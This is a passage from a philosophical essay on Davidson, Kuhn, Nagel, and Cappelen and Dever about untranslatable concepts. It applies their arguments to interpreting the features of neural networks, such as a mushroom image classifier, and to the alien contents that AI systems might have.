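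Byrne suggests a better reading, on which Davidson asks how we could ever find out that translation had failed. Suppose aliens produce strings of symbols that defeat every attempt at translation. We might try to show that a string means something by showing that it is true, since only a meaningful sentence can be true. But to do that, we would apparently need a theorem of the form "the string is true if and only if p", where p is its translation. This reading also explains why Davidson argues separately against partial failure, which would already be impossible if a sentence had to be translatable into English to be true.

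Byrne admits that this version is too sketchy to convince, because there may be other ways to find out. The aliens might exchange strings and then build a bridge, each group arriving with the parts the others need. We would have good reason to think the strings carried instructions, even though we couldn't translate any of them. Davidson could answer that the bridge gives us a start on translation, because we can now look for strings that go with beams and bolts. That seems right, but it shows only that a total failure to translate might not last. Byrne leaves the question open, and thinks the answer depends on whether rational agents with minds like ours must share some of our concepts, such as basic logical or physical ones.

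### Ketches, yawls and charity

Goldberg thinks Davidson could have left out everything so far, because the argument against partial failure also applies to total failure. If we could never judge that other people's concepts are radically different from ours, we could never judge that their whole language is untranslatable.

This second argument begins with an everyday problem. When someone says something that seems false, you can explain it by a false belief or by a difference in what they mean by a word. Suppose a ketch sails past and your companion says, "Look at that handsome yawl." Ketches and yawls are both sailing boats with two masts, but they differ in where the smaller mast stands. Your companion may have mistaken the boat for a yawl. But if he has good eyesight and a clear view, he more probably uses "yawl" for the boats you call ketches.

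An interpreter who starts from nothing faces this problem with every sentence. At best, she can tell that a speaker holds a sentence true. She can't work out what he believes until she knows what his words mean, and vice versa. Davidson's solution is to assume that the speaker is right about most things and then work out the meanings. As far as possible, she matches each of his sentences with conditions she thinks hold when he accepts it. She can still count him wrong where the mistake is easy to explain, for example because he couldn't see properly.

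This is the principle of charity. Davidson thinks that no one can interpret a speaker without following it. Goldberg says that in his later work Davidson applied it mainly to basic cases, in which a speaker's remarks vary with what is visible around him. In such cases the interpreter assumes that the speaker believes roughly what she would believe in his place.

Tarski relied on translation to exclude wrong readings of a sentence, and charity can exclude some of them instead. Suppose the interpreter reads "nieve" as "grass" and "blanca" as "green", so that "La nieve es blanca" comes out true. Spanish speakers also accept "La leche es blanca", which she would have to read as "Milk is green". To keep her reading, she would have to credit them with an absurd belief or reinterpret "leche" and many other words. A proxy function of the kind Quine described reinterprets all of these words together,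 so charity would not rule it out. Goldberg notes that Davidson accepted some indeterminacy in interpretation but considered the remaining differences insignificant.

Davidson applies the same reasoning to partial failures of translation. Suppose the aliens reject a sentence that we translate as something nearly all of us believe. We could say they have a different concept, or we could retranslate and say they have a different opinion. He claims that no general principle or evidence can force us to choose either description. So a relativist can't point to the untranslated part of a language and show that it contains different concepts rather than different beliefs.

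The mushroom classifier has a feature that responds to rotten specimens of most species and also to healthy shaggy ink caps. One inspector says that the feature represents decay and is wrong about ink caps. Another says that it represents dark, wet, collapsing flesh and is right about them. Charity favours the second description, although the first also fits every response. An inspector's list of a network's errors therefore depends partly on which concepts she has credited it with. (Whether a classifier has beliefs at all, so that charity applies to it, is another matter.)

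However, the claim that nothing can "force" us to choose sets a high standard for evidence. In the boat example, the companion's good eyesight was evidence that he used "yawl" differently, and you could get more by asking him where the smaller mast stands. Evidence in science rarely forces a choice either, but it often makes one explanation much better than another. Davidson has shown that we can always redescribe a difference of concept as a difference of belief if we make other adjustments, but not that the redescription is always as good an explanation.

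Wang (2009), in *On Davidson's Refutation of Conceptual Schemes and Conceptual Relativism*, objects that charity assumes too much agreement about which sentences are even candidates for truth. Suppose a practitioner of traditional Chinese medicine says that a patient's spleen hurts because it has an excess of yin. Wang argues that a Western physician wouldn't call this false, because she can't tell what would make it true. The two aren't answering the same question, so an interpreter has no disagreement to attribute to either their concepts or their beliefs. But Davidson allows for gaps of this kind. The two practitioners still agree about patients, spleens and pain, and the remark about yin puzzles the physician only because she understands the rest of the sentence.

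### What the argument allows

Davidson grants that a language may contain simple predicates that match no predicate in another language. He says we can recognize such a gap because the two languages share an ontology and pick out the same objects. But he finds a failure of translation unintelligible if there is no successful translation around it.

The argument therefore leaves room for single untranslatable features in a network. One of the classifier's features responds to an overall look that no description captures. The researchers can examine the same photographs the classifier processes, list the ones that make the feature respond, and check that every description they write picks out a different set from that list. Davidson requires nothing more to make sense of a gap in translation. The feature that nobody could ever learn also meets this requirement, since the researchers can list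 its photographs too.

It is less clear how many such gaps there could be. Byrne describes a language called Mini-English, which is English without some vocabulary that the remaining words can't define, such as its colour words. People who spoke only Mini-English could lack colour concepts, and their scheme would then be part of ours. This naturally suggests that our scheme could be part of a larger one, as Thomas Nagel also argued, though Byrne concedes that this step isn't entirely straightforward. Still, a Mini-English philosopher could repeat Davidson's argument and wrongly conclude that nobody had concepts beyond those of Mini-English.

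Davidson's defenders can say that the missing colour words are only a local gap. The Mini-English speakers agree with us about apples, paint and traffic lights. They could watch us sort these things in a way they couldn't describe and work out that we have words they lack. Davidson concluded that we could never judge other people's concepts to be *radically* different from ours, and a missing colour vocabulary may not be a radical difference.

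This reply works, but it weakens the thesis. Byrne takes Davidson to hold that every possible language translates into English, and Mini-English is a serious problem for that claim. The weaker claim survives, but it doesn't limit how far another scheme might go beyond ours. If we kept adding predicates that our language can't match to an alien language, the part we share would stay the same size but become a tiny fraction of what the aliens can express. Davidson requires a background of "generally successful translation" but gives no way to measure it. In a reply to Davidson that Wang quotes, Quine treated the matter as one of degree. He said that where he had written of a very alien scheme, he could have written of a language "awkward or baffling to translate".

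Treating translatability as a matter of degree also suits networks better. Researchers might name nine-tenths of the entries in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary, or only a tenth. Either way, they could use the shared inputs to locate the entries they couldn't name. Davidson's argument gives them no reason to expect the higher figure.

### Asking one model about another

Some philosophers have tried to show step by step that an untranslatable scheme is possible. Suppose we can translate Saturnian into English, and the Saturnians can translate Plutonian into Saturnian, but Plutonian doesn't translate into English. Small differences between neighbouring languages might add up until we reached a language we couldn't translate at all. Davidson asks how we would know that a Saturnian was translating Plutonian. If the Saturnian told us so, we would have to wonder whether we had translated that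 claim correctly.

Interpretability researchers already use one model to explain another. Chiaburu and colleagues, for example, had language models both write and test the explanations of dictionary entries. Suppose one model writes that a feature responds to "solemn" mushroom caps, and another uses this label to pick out the right photographs. This shows that the two models use "solemn" in the same way, but people may use it differently, and a mycologist given the label might choose quite different caps. Researchers should have people make the predictions too before relying on the explanation.

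A model might also write that it understands what a feature tracks but that English has no way to express it. It would then be in the Saturnian's position. The researchers could take its statement at face value only if they had reason to think that "understands" and "express" mean in its output what they mean in ordinary English.

Davidson considers only what the Saturnian tells us, but we could also look at what he does. If he regularly carried out Plutonian instructions correctly, we would have some evidence that he understood Plutonian. Researchers could similarly show the explaining model new photographs and ask it to sort them as the feature does. If it succeeded where people using its best descriptions failed, that would be evidence that it was tracking something those descriptions left out. The researchers would still have to understand the model well enough to give it the task, but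 they wouldn't have to believe anything it wrote about the feature.

### Different schemes in one language

Davidson infers that if there are no untranslatable languages, there are no alternative conceptual schemes, because he identifies schemes with sets of intertranslatable languages. *In defence of a Dogma* (Nevo, 2004) argues that this inference rests on an equivocation and uses Davidson's own work to construct counterexamples. Wang cites Nevo for the claim that a single language can contain alternative schemes.

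For Aune, a conceptual scheme is a way of systematizing what we say, and one language allows many. English speakers can use an older zoology that groups snakes and turtles together as reptiles, or a classification that draws on physiology and DNA and puts turtles closer to birds than to snakes. Bertrand Russell thought that the world consists of events in space-time, so that a chair is really a long series of chair-events. Gottfried Leibniz thought that it consists of monads, which last through time but take up no space. Aune says that the two philosophers had different conceptual schemes even though they could understand each other's language. Wang similarly finds it absurd to suppose that all speakers of Chinese share a scheme just because they speak Chinese.

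Davidson's best defense is that he was attacking relativists who think a scheme has its own truths, which people with a different scheme can't even state. Leibniz's view doesn't fit that description, since Russell could state it and say why he thought it was false. Davidson never objected to contrasts that we can describe in a single language. He accepts, for instance, that relativity theory's definition of simultaneity gave a whole branch of science a new look. Aune agrees with him that there is only one world and that factual truth is correspondence to it. Much of their disagreement is over what to call a "scheme". If Davidson's argument is sound, it rules out one kind of relativism but still allows for all the different ways of classifying things.

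Networks may well differ from people in Aune's sense even where translation succeeds. Suppose the mushroom classifier has features for white gills, a ring on the stem and pale caps, all of which have ordinary names. It might still group a poisonous species with an edible lookalike, while a mycologist who classifies by ancestry would put them far apart. An inspector who correctly named every feature would still need to find out how the network combined them.

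### Neither different nor one

Davidson writes that if we can't make sense of the claim that conceptual schemes are different, we can't make sense of the claim that they are one. He therefore explicitly refuses to conclude that all speakers share a single scheme. He wants to give up the distinction between a scheme and neutral material altogether. That leaves people, their languages, and the familiar objects that make their sentences true or false.

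Goldberg thinks that Davidson isn't entitled to refuse to say that there is one scheme. Davidson identified schemes with sets of intertranslatable languages and thinks that all languages are intertranslatable, so by his own definition there is exactly one scheme. He also remarked that people who believe in only one scheme are still under the influence of the idea of schemes, since "even monotheists have religion". He later explained that talk of a single scheme suggests that we know what a second one would be, and he thinks we don't. Goldberg replies that we can pick out a set without having a second one to compare it with. For example, we know what we mean by the set of all logically possible worlds, though there is only one such set. If we want a contrast for the set of all languages, we can use noises that aren't language.

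Goldberg is right about the definition. Davidson's refusal makes more sense if "scheme" also implies something imposed on neutral material, because he had argued that this picture is unintelligible. A set of languages can exist without being a scheme in that sense.

The argument doesn't show on either reading that a capable network must share human concepts. Davidson was writing about creatures we recognize as speakers, and he concluded only that we could not judge their concepts to be radically different from ours. If researchers failed to translate anything inside a network, his followers could say that it had no language, but not that its features matched human concepts. Those features would still determine what the network did.

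## Kuhn's view that some terms can be learned but not translated

Davidson allowed that one language may contain a few terms with no equivalent in another. Thomas Kuhn, an American historian and philosopher of science, thought old scientific books are full of such terms. He also thought a modern reader can learn to use these terms without being able to translate them.

Kuhn's starting point was a common experience among historians, which he describes in *Dubbing and Redubbing*. A historian opens an outdated scientific text and finds passages that make no sense. Often the historian has misunderstood a few of the words, though the passages may seem to show the author's ignorance. Aristotle's remarks about motion, for instance, are puzzling until the historian discovers that the word translated as "motion" covers every change from one state to another, such as a sick man's recovery.

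### From different worlds to a few terms

In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Kuhn argued that scientists usually work within a paradigm, a shared framework of theories, methods and model solutions, and that in a revolution they replace one paradigm with another. He called the old and new paradigms incommensurable. Sankey (1993), in *Kuhn's Changing Concept of Incommensurability*, finds three claims in this term. Rival scientists disagree about which problems a theory must solve and what counts as solving them. They also use the same words for different concepts. For example, mass is conserved in Newton's physics but convertible with energy in Einstein's, so an equation that looks the same in both can state different laws. Finally, they "practice their trades in different worlds", a phrase that Kuhn said he could not explain further.

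Many critics took Kuhn to mean that the two sides in a revolution can't understand each other and have no rational way to choose between their theories. According to Kindi (2017), in *A Reconsideration of the Relation Between Kuhnian Incommensurability and Translation*, Kuhn answered in 1970 that the two sides could become translators of each other's work. He later decided that he had really been describing language learning, and he began to equate incommensurability with untranslatability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Incommensurability of Scientific Theories* calls this later idea "taxonomic" incommensurability, to distinguish it from the "methodological" kind.

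Kuhn borrowed the word "incommensurable" from geometry, where it describes two lengths that have no common unit. In a right triangle with two equal short sides, for example, no unit of length, however small, fits a whole number of times into both the long side and a short side. We can still compare the two lengths as precisely as we like. Kuhn likewise thought that scientists could compare incommensurable theories, though they couldn't state both in full in one language.

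Translation between two theories fails only if one lacks the means to define a term of the other. A change in the meaning of words isn't enough to make the theories incommensurable. Sankey points out that two words might swap meanings, which a translator could handle easily, and that a phrase can often replace a missing word. In 1983 Kuhn limited his claim to a small group of terms, usually ones defined through each other. The other terms that two theories share keep their meanings. Kuhn said that this had been his view all along, at least about language. Sankey thinks this was far from obvious in 1962, while McDowell (2025) agrees with Kuhn that the thesis was always local.

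The local thesis differs from Quine's. Quine held that many translations could be equally correct, but Kuhn thought that most of Quine's arguments could just as well show that there is often no correct translation. Kuhn also believed that a historian can find out what a foreign term refers to, although it may be hard. He said that translation always involves compromise, and Sankey observes that a translation can be a compromise only if there is something for it to get right.

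### Air without phlogiston

Kuhn's best-known example comes from eighteenth-century chemistry. Many chemists then thought that combustible things contain a substance called phlogiston and release it as they burn. They thought a candle under a jar goes out because air can absorb only a limited amount of phlogiston. They also thought that a metal was a compound of phlogiston and a powdery "calx", and that strong heat could drive the phlogiston out. Antoine Lavoisier argued instead that burning things take up oxygen from the air, and his theory became the basis of modern chemistry. The English chemist Joseph Priestley, who defended phlogiston for the rest of his life, described the disagreement as being over whether each metal contains phlogiston united to its own calx or all metals are simple substances.

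In 1774 Priestley heated the calx of mercury and collected a gas in which a candle burned with unusual brightness. He called the gas "dephlogisticated air", because he thought it contained so little phlogiston that it could absorb a great deal. We would call it oxygen. But chemists sometimes also used the phrase for ordinary air enriched with oxygen. When they used it to mean air from which phlogiston had been removed, it referred to nothing, because phlogiston doesn't exist.

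The philosopher Philip Kitcher argued that a historian can translate "dephlogisticated air" case by case, writing "oxygen" in one place and something else in another. Kuhn accepted that we can often use modern chemistry to identify what the phrase refers to, but he denied that this is translation. Suppose Priestley had written, "Dephlogisticated air keeps a candle burning longer than common air because it has less phlogiston in it to begin with." If we replace the first two words with "oxygen", the sentence starts with a truth of modern chemistry and then explains it by a substance that doesn't exist. The explanation was easy to follow in the original wording because "dephlogisticated" means lacking phlogiston.

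The word "dephlogisticated" is harder to translate in other phrases. According to *Elements and Atoms*, Priestley's "nitrous air" was nitric oxide, and his "dephlogisticated nitrous air" was nitrous oxide. A candle goes out in the first gas and burns well in the second, so the name made sense to him. But nitrous oxide has one oxygen atom for every two of nitrogen, whereas nitric oxide has one for one. A translator who had learned from "dephlogisticated air" to read "dephlogisticated" as "richer in oxygen" would wrongly conclude that nitrous oxide is the richer of the two in oxygen.

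Defining "phlogiston" instead would require the word "principle", which meant a constituent that gives its own character to whatever contains it. Phlogiston was the principle that made things combustible and gave metals their metallic qualities. Modern chemistry has no principles in this sense. It counts metals as elements, while phlogiston chemists thought metals were compounds. Kuhn concluded that a reader has to learn "phlogiston", "principle" and "element" together before she can use any of them. Lavoisier's vocabulary isn't fully modern either. Priestley reports that his opponents called oxygen the principle of universal acidity, which no chemist would say today.

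The two theories could still be tested against each other. *The Hidden History of Phlogiston* discusses Kitcher's view that neither clearly fit the evidence better at first, and that the phlogiston theory ran into trouble with new evidence in the 1780s. Much of this evidence concerned weight. The combined products of burning weigh more than the original material, which suggests that the material absorbed something. Both sides could measure these weights without first agreeing on what "element" meant.

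### How a reader learns the old terms

A modern student can learn to talk about phlogiston from examples. She reads that charcoal is rich in phlogiston because it burns almost completely away, and that heating a calx with charcoal turns it back into metal because phlogiston passes from the charcoal to the calx. She also reads that a mouse shut in a jar soon spoils the air by breathing phlogiston into it. If she then learns that a sprig of mint can restore the spoiled air, she can work out that Priestley would say the plant removed the phlogiston. She can apply "phlogiston" to this new case without ever having seen the word replaced by modern ones.

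Kuhn describes this kind of learning in more detail for Newton's mechanics. Students already know how to talk about objects, places, times and speeds. They learn "force", "mass" and "weight" mainly from examples, together with statements of the laws, and hardly at all from definitions. To learn "force", they need examples of motion with and without it. Kuhn remembered a teacher sliding a block of ice across a sheet of glass to show that motion can continue without a force, which contradicted what he had assumed.

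Students can learn the same term from different examples. One student might learn "mass" from Newton's second law, by seeing how a known force accelerates different bodies, and later learn the law of gravity as a discovery about masses. Another might learn "mass" from the law of gravity and later learn the second law as the discovery. They will agree about ordinary cases and won't notice the difference. But if the moon's orbit didn't fit the theory, the first student would be willing to change the law of gravity, while the second would feel that changing it altered what "mass" meant.

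In *Kuhn, Pedagogy, and Practice*, Patton makes training of this kind central to explaining incommensurability. She is replying to Moti Mizrahi, who argued that Kuhn has no good argument for the incommensurability of successive paradigms. Her emphasis on training helps explain why scientists from different traditions misunderstand each other. However, a term learned from examples can still be translatable. Children learn "dog" from examples, and it can be translated.

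### Kinds that may not overlap

In the last fifteen years of his career, as McDonough (2003) notes, Kuhn increasingly traced incommensurability to kind terms, the words a language uses to sort things into kinds. In English these are roughly the nouns that can follow "a" or "an", alone or in a phrase. In *The Road Since Structure*, Kuhn (1990) proposes a no-overlap principle, which says that two kind terms may not apply to the same thing unless one kind includes the other. An animal can be both a dog and a mammal, because all dogs are mammals, but nothing is both a dog and a cat. If people found an animal that was both, they would have to redraw part of their classification rather than just add a word, as zoologists did for the platypus.

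Astronomy has a small example of two classifications that cut across each other. Ptolemy, a second-century astronomer, put the earth at the centre of the universe and counted the sun and moon as planets, while Copernicus put the sun at the centre and counted the earth as a planet.

| Body | Ptolemy | Copernicus |
|---|---|---|
| Sun | planet | not a planet |
| Moon | planet | not a planet |
| Mars | planet | planet |
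| Earth | not a planet | planet |

Suppose a follower of Copernicus wants to add Ptolemy's kind "planet" to his own vocabulary under the name "wanderer". Mars is both a wanderer and a planet in the Copernican sense, but neither kind contains all of the other. Using "wanderer" as a kind term alongside "planet" therefore breaks the no-overlap principle. He can still use it in a history lecture, provided that everyone knows which classification he is using. Kuhn thought that historians become bilingual in this way and have to keep track of which language they are speaking.

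A Copernican can pick out exactly the bodies that Ptolemy called planets without a new kind term, by listing the sun, the moon, Mercury, Venus, Mars, Jupiter and Saturn. But the list doesn't explain what Ptolemy thought they had in common. Kuhn makes a similar point about "water". He says that chemists in 1750 used the word only for the liquid and treated ice and steam as different substances. A modern chemist can pick out the same samples with "liquid H₂O", but Kuhn thought that this phrase still left something out, because chemists in 1750 considered being liquid essential to water, while modern chemists consider it only one of the states that H₂O can be in.

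For Kuhn, therefore, a translation must do more than tell the reader what a word applies to. It must also fit into the old sentences and preserve the connections between them. If a description of what they apply to were enough, "planet" and "water" would be translatable. The phlogiston terms are more difficult, but historians' books show that a long enough explanation in ordinary English can convey a good deal even about them. Kuhn would say that such an explanation teaches the reader a new language. He may be right, but a concept that is untranslatable in his sense can still be explained in words.

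### Explaining the untranslatable in English

The American philosopher Hilary Putnam accused Kuhn of refuting himself because of the historians' explanations. If Galileo's ideas were incommensurable with ours, Putnam wrote, "to go on to describe them at length is totally incoherent". Davidson made the same complaint more politely, remarking that Kuhn was brilliant at describing past science in modern language.

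*In defence of untranslatability* (Sankey, 1990) sets out the reasoning behind the charge. Someone might argue in English that a foreign language can't be translated into English, and support this by explaining in English what its words mean. If his explanations are correct, he has translated the words, so his conclusion is false.

Sankey accepts this argument but thinks it doesn't apply to Kuhn's claim. It applies only when the language that can't express an idea is also the one used to explain it. Kuhn's claim is about two theories, each with a special vocabulary that forms only part of a language such as English. Speakers can use the rest of English to discuss both. Sankey cites a discussion by Paul Feyerabend, who introduced the idea of incommensurability at the same time as Kuhn. Medieval physicists believed that a thrown stone keeps moving because the thrower has given it an "impetus",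 an inner force that pushes it along. In Newton's mechanics a body needs no force to keep moving at a steady speed, so his theory has no place for impetus. Feyerabend could explain the idea in English and show that Newton's principles can't define it, without having to express it in Newton's terms.

This clears Kuhn of contradicting himself, but it greatly weakens his claim. If ordinary English words are enough to explain impetus, then impetus can be translated into English, and only the vocabulary of Newtonian mechanics can't express it. That is much less surprising. Nobody would call the rules of bridge untranslatable just because they can't be stated in the vocabulary of chess.

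Sankey might answer that English can express the idea only by adopting the word "impetus". One of his examples suggests this answer. He says English can state when a sentence of the old theory is true, because "Projectile bodies have impetus" is true if and only if projectile bodies have impetus. But this helps only a reader who already knows what "impetus" means, and Sankey says later in the paper that translating by changing a language isn't strictly translation. So either English already had the resources to express the idea, and the idea was translatable into English, or English gained them by adopting the old term, and its speakers had to learn something new. Kuhn's claim of untranslatability into English as a whole holds only in the second case.

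Putnam also argued that if we couldn't translate other people's words, we couldn't understand them and would have no reason to regard the speakers as thinkers. Sankey replies that understanding doesn't require translation. Bilingual people don't translate in their heads while they talk, and children learn a first language without having another to translate it into. Translators also have to know what foreign words mean before they can translate them.

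I think this reply refutes Putnam's assumption, and it doesn't depend on the distinction between English and its parts. But it leaves open whether any particular term is untranslatable. A bilingual may understand a word that has no equivalent in her first language, but her fluency alone doesn't show that the word has none, because someone would have to try to translate it and fail.

Kuhn describes local failures of translation, of the kind Davidson allowed, and he agrees with Davidson that the two languages must have a great deal in common. Without this overlap, Kuhn says, a member of one community would have no "bridgeheads" from which to learn the other's terms.

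### Learning a network's groupings by practice

Kuhn believed that animals also sort things into kinds, using a mental mechanism that existed before language and probably evolved first for the senses, especially sight. His account of classification therefore doesn't depend on speech, and we can ask what it would predict for an image classifier.

Kuhn's view would predict that most of the classifier's features have ordinary names and that the exceptions come in groups. Suppose the mushroom classifier has three features that respond to cap surfaces, and that each feature's response depends partly on the other two. Researchers who label features one at a time would probably write three poor labels, because an accurate account of any one feature would have to mention the others. Printing the labels in a glossary wouldn't help much. A mycologist might do better with several hundred photographs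 with all three responses printed underneath, since she could learn the three features together. Researchers could test this by comparing her with someone who studied the features separately.

People who learned these features would then be in the position of Kuhn's bilinguals. The classifier's closest match for "decayed" also responds to healthy shaggy ink caps. An inspector who has learned this grouping and reports that a specimen is "decayed" has to say whether she means the classifier's grouping or the ordinary one. Like the two students of Newton, two inspectors who learned the classifier's grouping from different photographs might agree for years and then disagree about an unusual mushroom.

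The no-overlap principle is harder to apply to networks because it concerns kinds, and most features are more like properties. A single photograph can activate features for white, spotted and damp at once, and an inspector can add a new property to her vocabulary without changing the ones she has. The principle fits the classifier's final answers better if the classifier has to choose one species for each photograph. A network could still have features that nobody can translate, but often for a different reason from Kuhn's. No description, however long, captures the feature for an overall look that the forager learned by practice. In that respect, the feature is a stronger example of something learnable but untranslatable than Ptolemy's planets.

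The analogy is weakest where it depends on what people have in common. Kuhn's communities were all human, and he thought that shared biology determines some aspects of how people classify things, although communities can still classify differently because they educate their members differently. A modern student of phlogiston has seen candles go out and has handled metal, as Priestley had. The mushroom classifier has had only photographs and labels, so anything it shares with a mycologist must come from those and from how it was built and trained.

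Researchers have an advantage over historians because they can give the classifier as many new photographs as they like and record its responses, whereas nobody can ask Priestley about a new gas. This will help a researcher learn a feature only if she can see the differences it responds to. Kuhn wrote only about people, who all had human vision, so he never had to consider a learner who couldn't see those differences.

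## The case that machines could have contents humans lack

Kuhn's historians could learn an unfamiliar concept if they worked at it long enough, but some people can never learn certain concepts. In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), the American philosopher Thomas Nagel gave the example of a person whose mental age stays at nine for life, and who will never grasp many truths that other adults understand. He imagined beings whose minds surpass ours by as much as ours surpass this person's, and suggested that they might understand things no human ever could.

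Nagel was arguing against a form of idealism, the view that whatever exists must be something we could conceive. Edward (2009), in *Nagel on Conceivability*, explains how broadly to read "could". Someone who has never seen snow may be unable to think of snow falling, but seeing a snowfall and being taught a little would give her the ability. The idealist therefore denies the existence only of things that nobody with roughly human faculties could ever learn to conceive. Becoming vastly more intelligent doesn't count as learning, because such a person would no longer be one of the "us" Nagel has in mind.

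As Nagel presents the argument, the idealist says that we need general concepts such as "exists" and "is true" even to say that some things are beyond our understanding, and that these concepts apply only to the specific kinds of thing we can conceive. The nine-year-olds suggest otherwise, because they know what it is for something to be true, yet some truths involve mathematical concepts that they will never acquire. It would be surprising if our minds were the first to have no such truths beyond them.

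Edward objects that this only explains why people find idealism hard to believe. Davidson, whom Nagel counted among the idealists, based his position on the claim that we don't understand truth apart from translation. Nagel never discusses the appeal to Tarski behind that claim. The omission matters less than Edward suggests, because the appeal has serious problems.

### Truths in words we already have

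Edward also shows how Davidson could agree with Nagel that some truths are beyond us, since Davidson denied only that another language could state truths that ours can't. Suppose a child who knows the rules of chess sees a player resign and asks why. The players explain, using the board, how the other side could have forced checkmate in four moves, but he can't follow, and tests show that he never will except in simple positions. He has every concept he needs, since the explanation mentions only kings, moves and other things he knows about. Superior beings might likewise state truths that English could express, but in sentences no human could understand.

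This reply works for Nagel's mathematical examples. Mathematicians define the limit of a sequence with words such as "every", "after" and "closer than", which a nine-year-old knows even if he could never follow the definition. It works less well for the colour words missing from Mini-English, because greater intelligence wouldn't help its speakers define "red" with the words they had. The reply is also of little use to an inspector. If the only English sentence that captured a network's distinction were too complicated for anyone to follow, Davidson could call the distinction translatable, but the inspector still wouldn't know what it was.

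McGinn, in *On the Concept of a Conceptual Scheme*, accepts that wholly alien concepts may exist but argues that we can't understand the claim that they do. To think about the concept of red, we must have the concept of red. So if we can think about an alien's concepts, we share them, and they aren't wholly alien. If we can't, we can only point at the alien and say "its conceptual scheme", without knowing what we are talking about.

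But a nine-year-old can understand that adults know things he will never understand. He can think of calculus as "what they do in that lesson", which tells him very little but lets him believe, correctly, that calculus exists. McGinn himself allows that we can refer to things we don't grasp. He also directs his argument at conceptual schemes that have nothing in common with ours, whereas researchers who find a strange feature in a network can at least list the inputs that activate it. He raises a harder problem in a footnote, where he suggests that if a creature's psychology were different enough from ours, "concept" might be the wrong word for anything in its head.

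### A factor with no name and maps nobody can read

Nagel's argument allows for facts that we can't conceive, but it gives no reason to think that a machine would represent them. In *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, Cappelen and Dever (2024) describe two machines that might represent such facts. Cappelen and Dever call a content alien if humans don't have it.

Suppose people in a community are dying younger than they used to, and nobody can work out why. Researchers give a data-mining system medical records, weather patterns, economic figures, court rulings, social media posts and traffic data. The system finds a pattern and identifies several carriers of the crucial factor, including some hospital patients, a flock of migrating birds and a recent area of high pressure. The factor might be a known parasite, or a new disease that researchers would only have to name. But it could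 also cut across categories such as "disease" and "violence", so that the researchers wouldn't know what sort of thing to look for.

In this example the researchers do know that the system is classifying things. Its output works like a predicate, although by hypothesis no English predicate, simple or complex, has the same content. The researchers might learn the category from examples, as the forager learned the look of certain mushrooms. If examples weren't enough, they could settle for the most similar category they already have.

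The other machine makes maps and is free to redesign its methods. Over time it adopts non-Euclidean geometries and projections that people find less and less natural. It merges spatial, temporal and political relations into a single layout, and the meaning of each symbol comes to depend on the other symbols. Such maps needn't contain anything like names and predicates that a translator could match one at a time. Cappelen and Dever think we might eventually be unable to recognize them as maps, or as meaningful at all.

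Familiar words don't guarantee familiar content. A credit-scoring system may print "Lucie is high risk", but Cappelen and Dever hold that we need a further argument to show that the output means that Lucie is high risk. They suggest that if the language model GPT-3 means anything by its sentences, it could be expressing contents that are neither true nor false, such as complex constraints on probabilities.

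A follower of Quine and Davidson might reply that radical translation will always produce some translation. Cappelen and Dever give two reasons to doubt this. One is that an interpreter might recognize that aliens were intelligently sorting objects, yet find that none of her own categories sorted them the same way. Davidson could accept this for particular predicates, because he allowed for gaps against a background of successful translation. Researchers have such a background for the data-mining system, since they can identify the patients, the birds and the weather it points to. So this reason counts against Davidson only if there are so many gaps that little of the background is left.

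The other reason, which they consider more important, is that radical translation has to start from, depending on the version, a speaker's beliefs and desires, her knowledge or her rational actions. An AI system may have none of these. (Whether networks have beliefs is disputed.) But Davidson could agree and conclude that the system's states have no content, which would leave nothing to translate. To resist that conclusion, Cappelen and Dever need another account of how a state could get content.

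### Alien metasemantics and the pet rock

It is a semantic fact that the name "Aristotle" refers to Aristotle. Metasemantics explains what makes it refer to him. Saul Kripke held that the name refers to Aristotle because a chain of earlier uses leads back to him. Paul Grice held that what an utterance means depends on what the speaker intends to communicate. Davidson held that it depends on which interpretation makes the best rational sense of what the speaker perceives and does.

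Cappelen and Dever argue that any such account holds because of facts about speakers that could have been different. Kripke's account fits English partly because we think a name belongs to the person at the start of the chain, whatever descriptions we associate with it. If we had ignored where names came from, a different account would have fitted our language. A system without intentions or perception may need yet another account. In their earlier book, *Making AI Intelligible* (2021), they tried to make existing accounts abstract enough to cover machines, as someone might by letting data input stand in for perception. In the later paper, they explore the possibility that this can't be done and that some machines have an alien metasemantics.

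GPT-3 learned partly from Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages. One suggestion is that the way Common Crawl extracts and stores text may help determine what GPT-3 means by "snow is white". Even if GPT-3's words get their meaning in an alien way (an alien metasemantics), their content need not be alien. GPT-3 might still mean that snow is white, but have come to mean it in an unusual way.

Cappelen and Dever then raise a problem for their own proposal. In their example, Alex claims that his pet rock is saying that it's snowing. Beth answers that the rock has no beliefs or intentions, takes part in no conventions and belongs to no chain of uses. Alex replies that these are human standards, and that a rock says that it's snowing by having a cluster of quartz crystals on its upper left side. If any property could give a thing content, nobody could show that Alex was wrong. Cappelen and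 Dever therefore accept that anyone who proposes an alien metasemantics has to explain why it is a metasemantics.

They compare content to a recession. Creatures without banks or jobs could still have a recession if their bartering slowed down. But their recession couldn't consist in everyone needing a haircut, which has nothing to do with economic growth. Similarly, if contents are truth conditions, a source of content must explain why a state would be true in some situations and false in others, which the arrangement of crystals in a rock can't do.

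This answer doesn't work for a system whose contents aren't truth conditions. For such a system, Cappelen and Dever propose asking what contents are for. They imagine an AI that helps guide the global economy. Its supposed contents are probability distributions over strategies for certain games, and it gets them from the games it simulates and from how stock markets react to its outputs. These might count as contents if they helped us judge how well the system did its job, as human contents help us judge whether people act and reason well. If human and machine contents didn't even share a purpose, we could look for common ground by asking why contents have the purposes they do. Cappelen and Dever see no limit in principle to how many further questions of this kind we might have to ask.

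The approach excludes the rock, but it also limits how alien a content can be, because we have reason to call something a content only if it does a job we recognize. If we never found common ground, we would have no better answer to Alex than Beth had. Cappelen and Dever come close to this problem when they suggest that the Common Crawl archive might fix GPT-3's meanings in a way we can't fully comprehend, since Alex could say the same about quartz. They concede that we might eventually decide some machines are too different from us for talk of content to apply.

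### Bridging and integration

If a machine has contents that humans lack, we can't translate its outputs, because a translation must have the same content as the original. Cappelen and Dever offer two substitutes for translation, bridging and integration.

Bridging means pairing the alien content with a different content of our own that serves well enough. Similarity may be enough. The logician Gottlob Frege thought two speakers were unlikely to attach exactly the same sense to a name, but he didn't think this stopped them from communicating. Overlap may also be enough, as when someone describes a painting in words and conveys part of what it shows.

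If a machine's contents neither resemble nor overlap with ours, we have to find some other systematic connection between them. For example, "ouch" expresses pain without stating anything, so it can't be true or false, but "I am in pain" is a statement. A listener who could deal only with statements might treat every "ouch" as "I am in pain" and manage quite well. Cappelen and Dever use "communication*" for exchanges of this kind, which work much like communication even though the two sides don't share contents. We can pair the two expressions because we know what people use "ouch" for, so connecting a machine's contents to ours would require similar knowledge of what its contents do.

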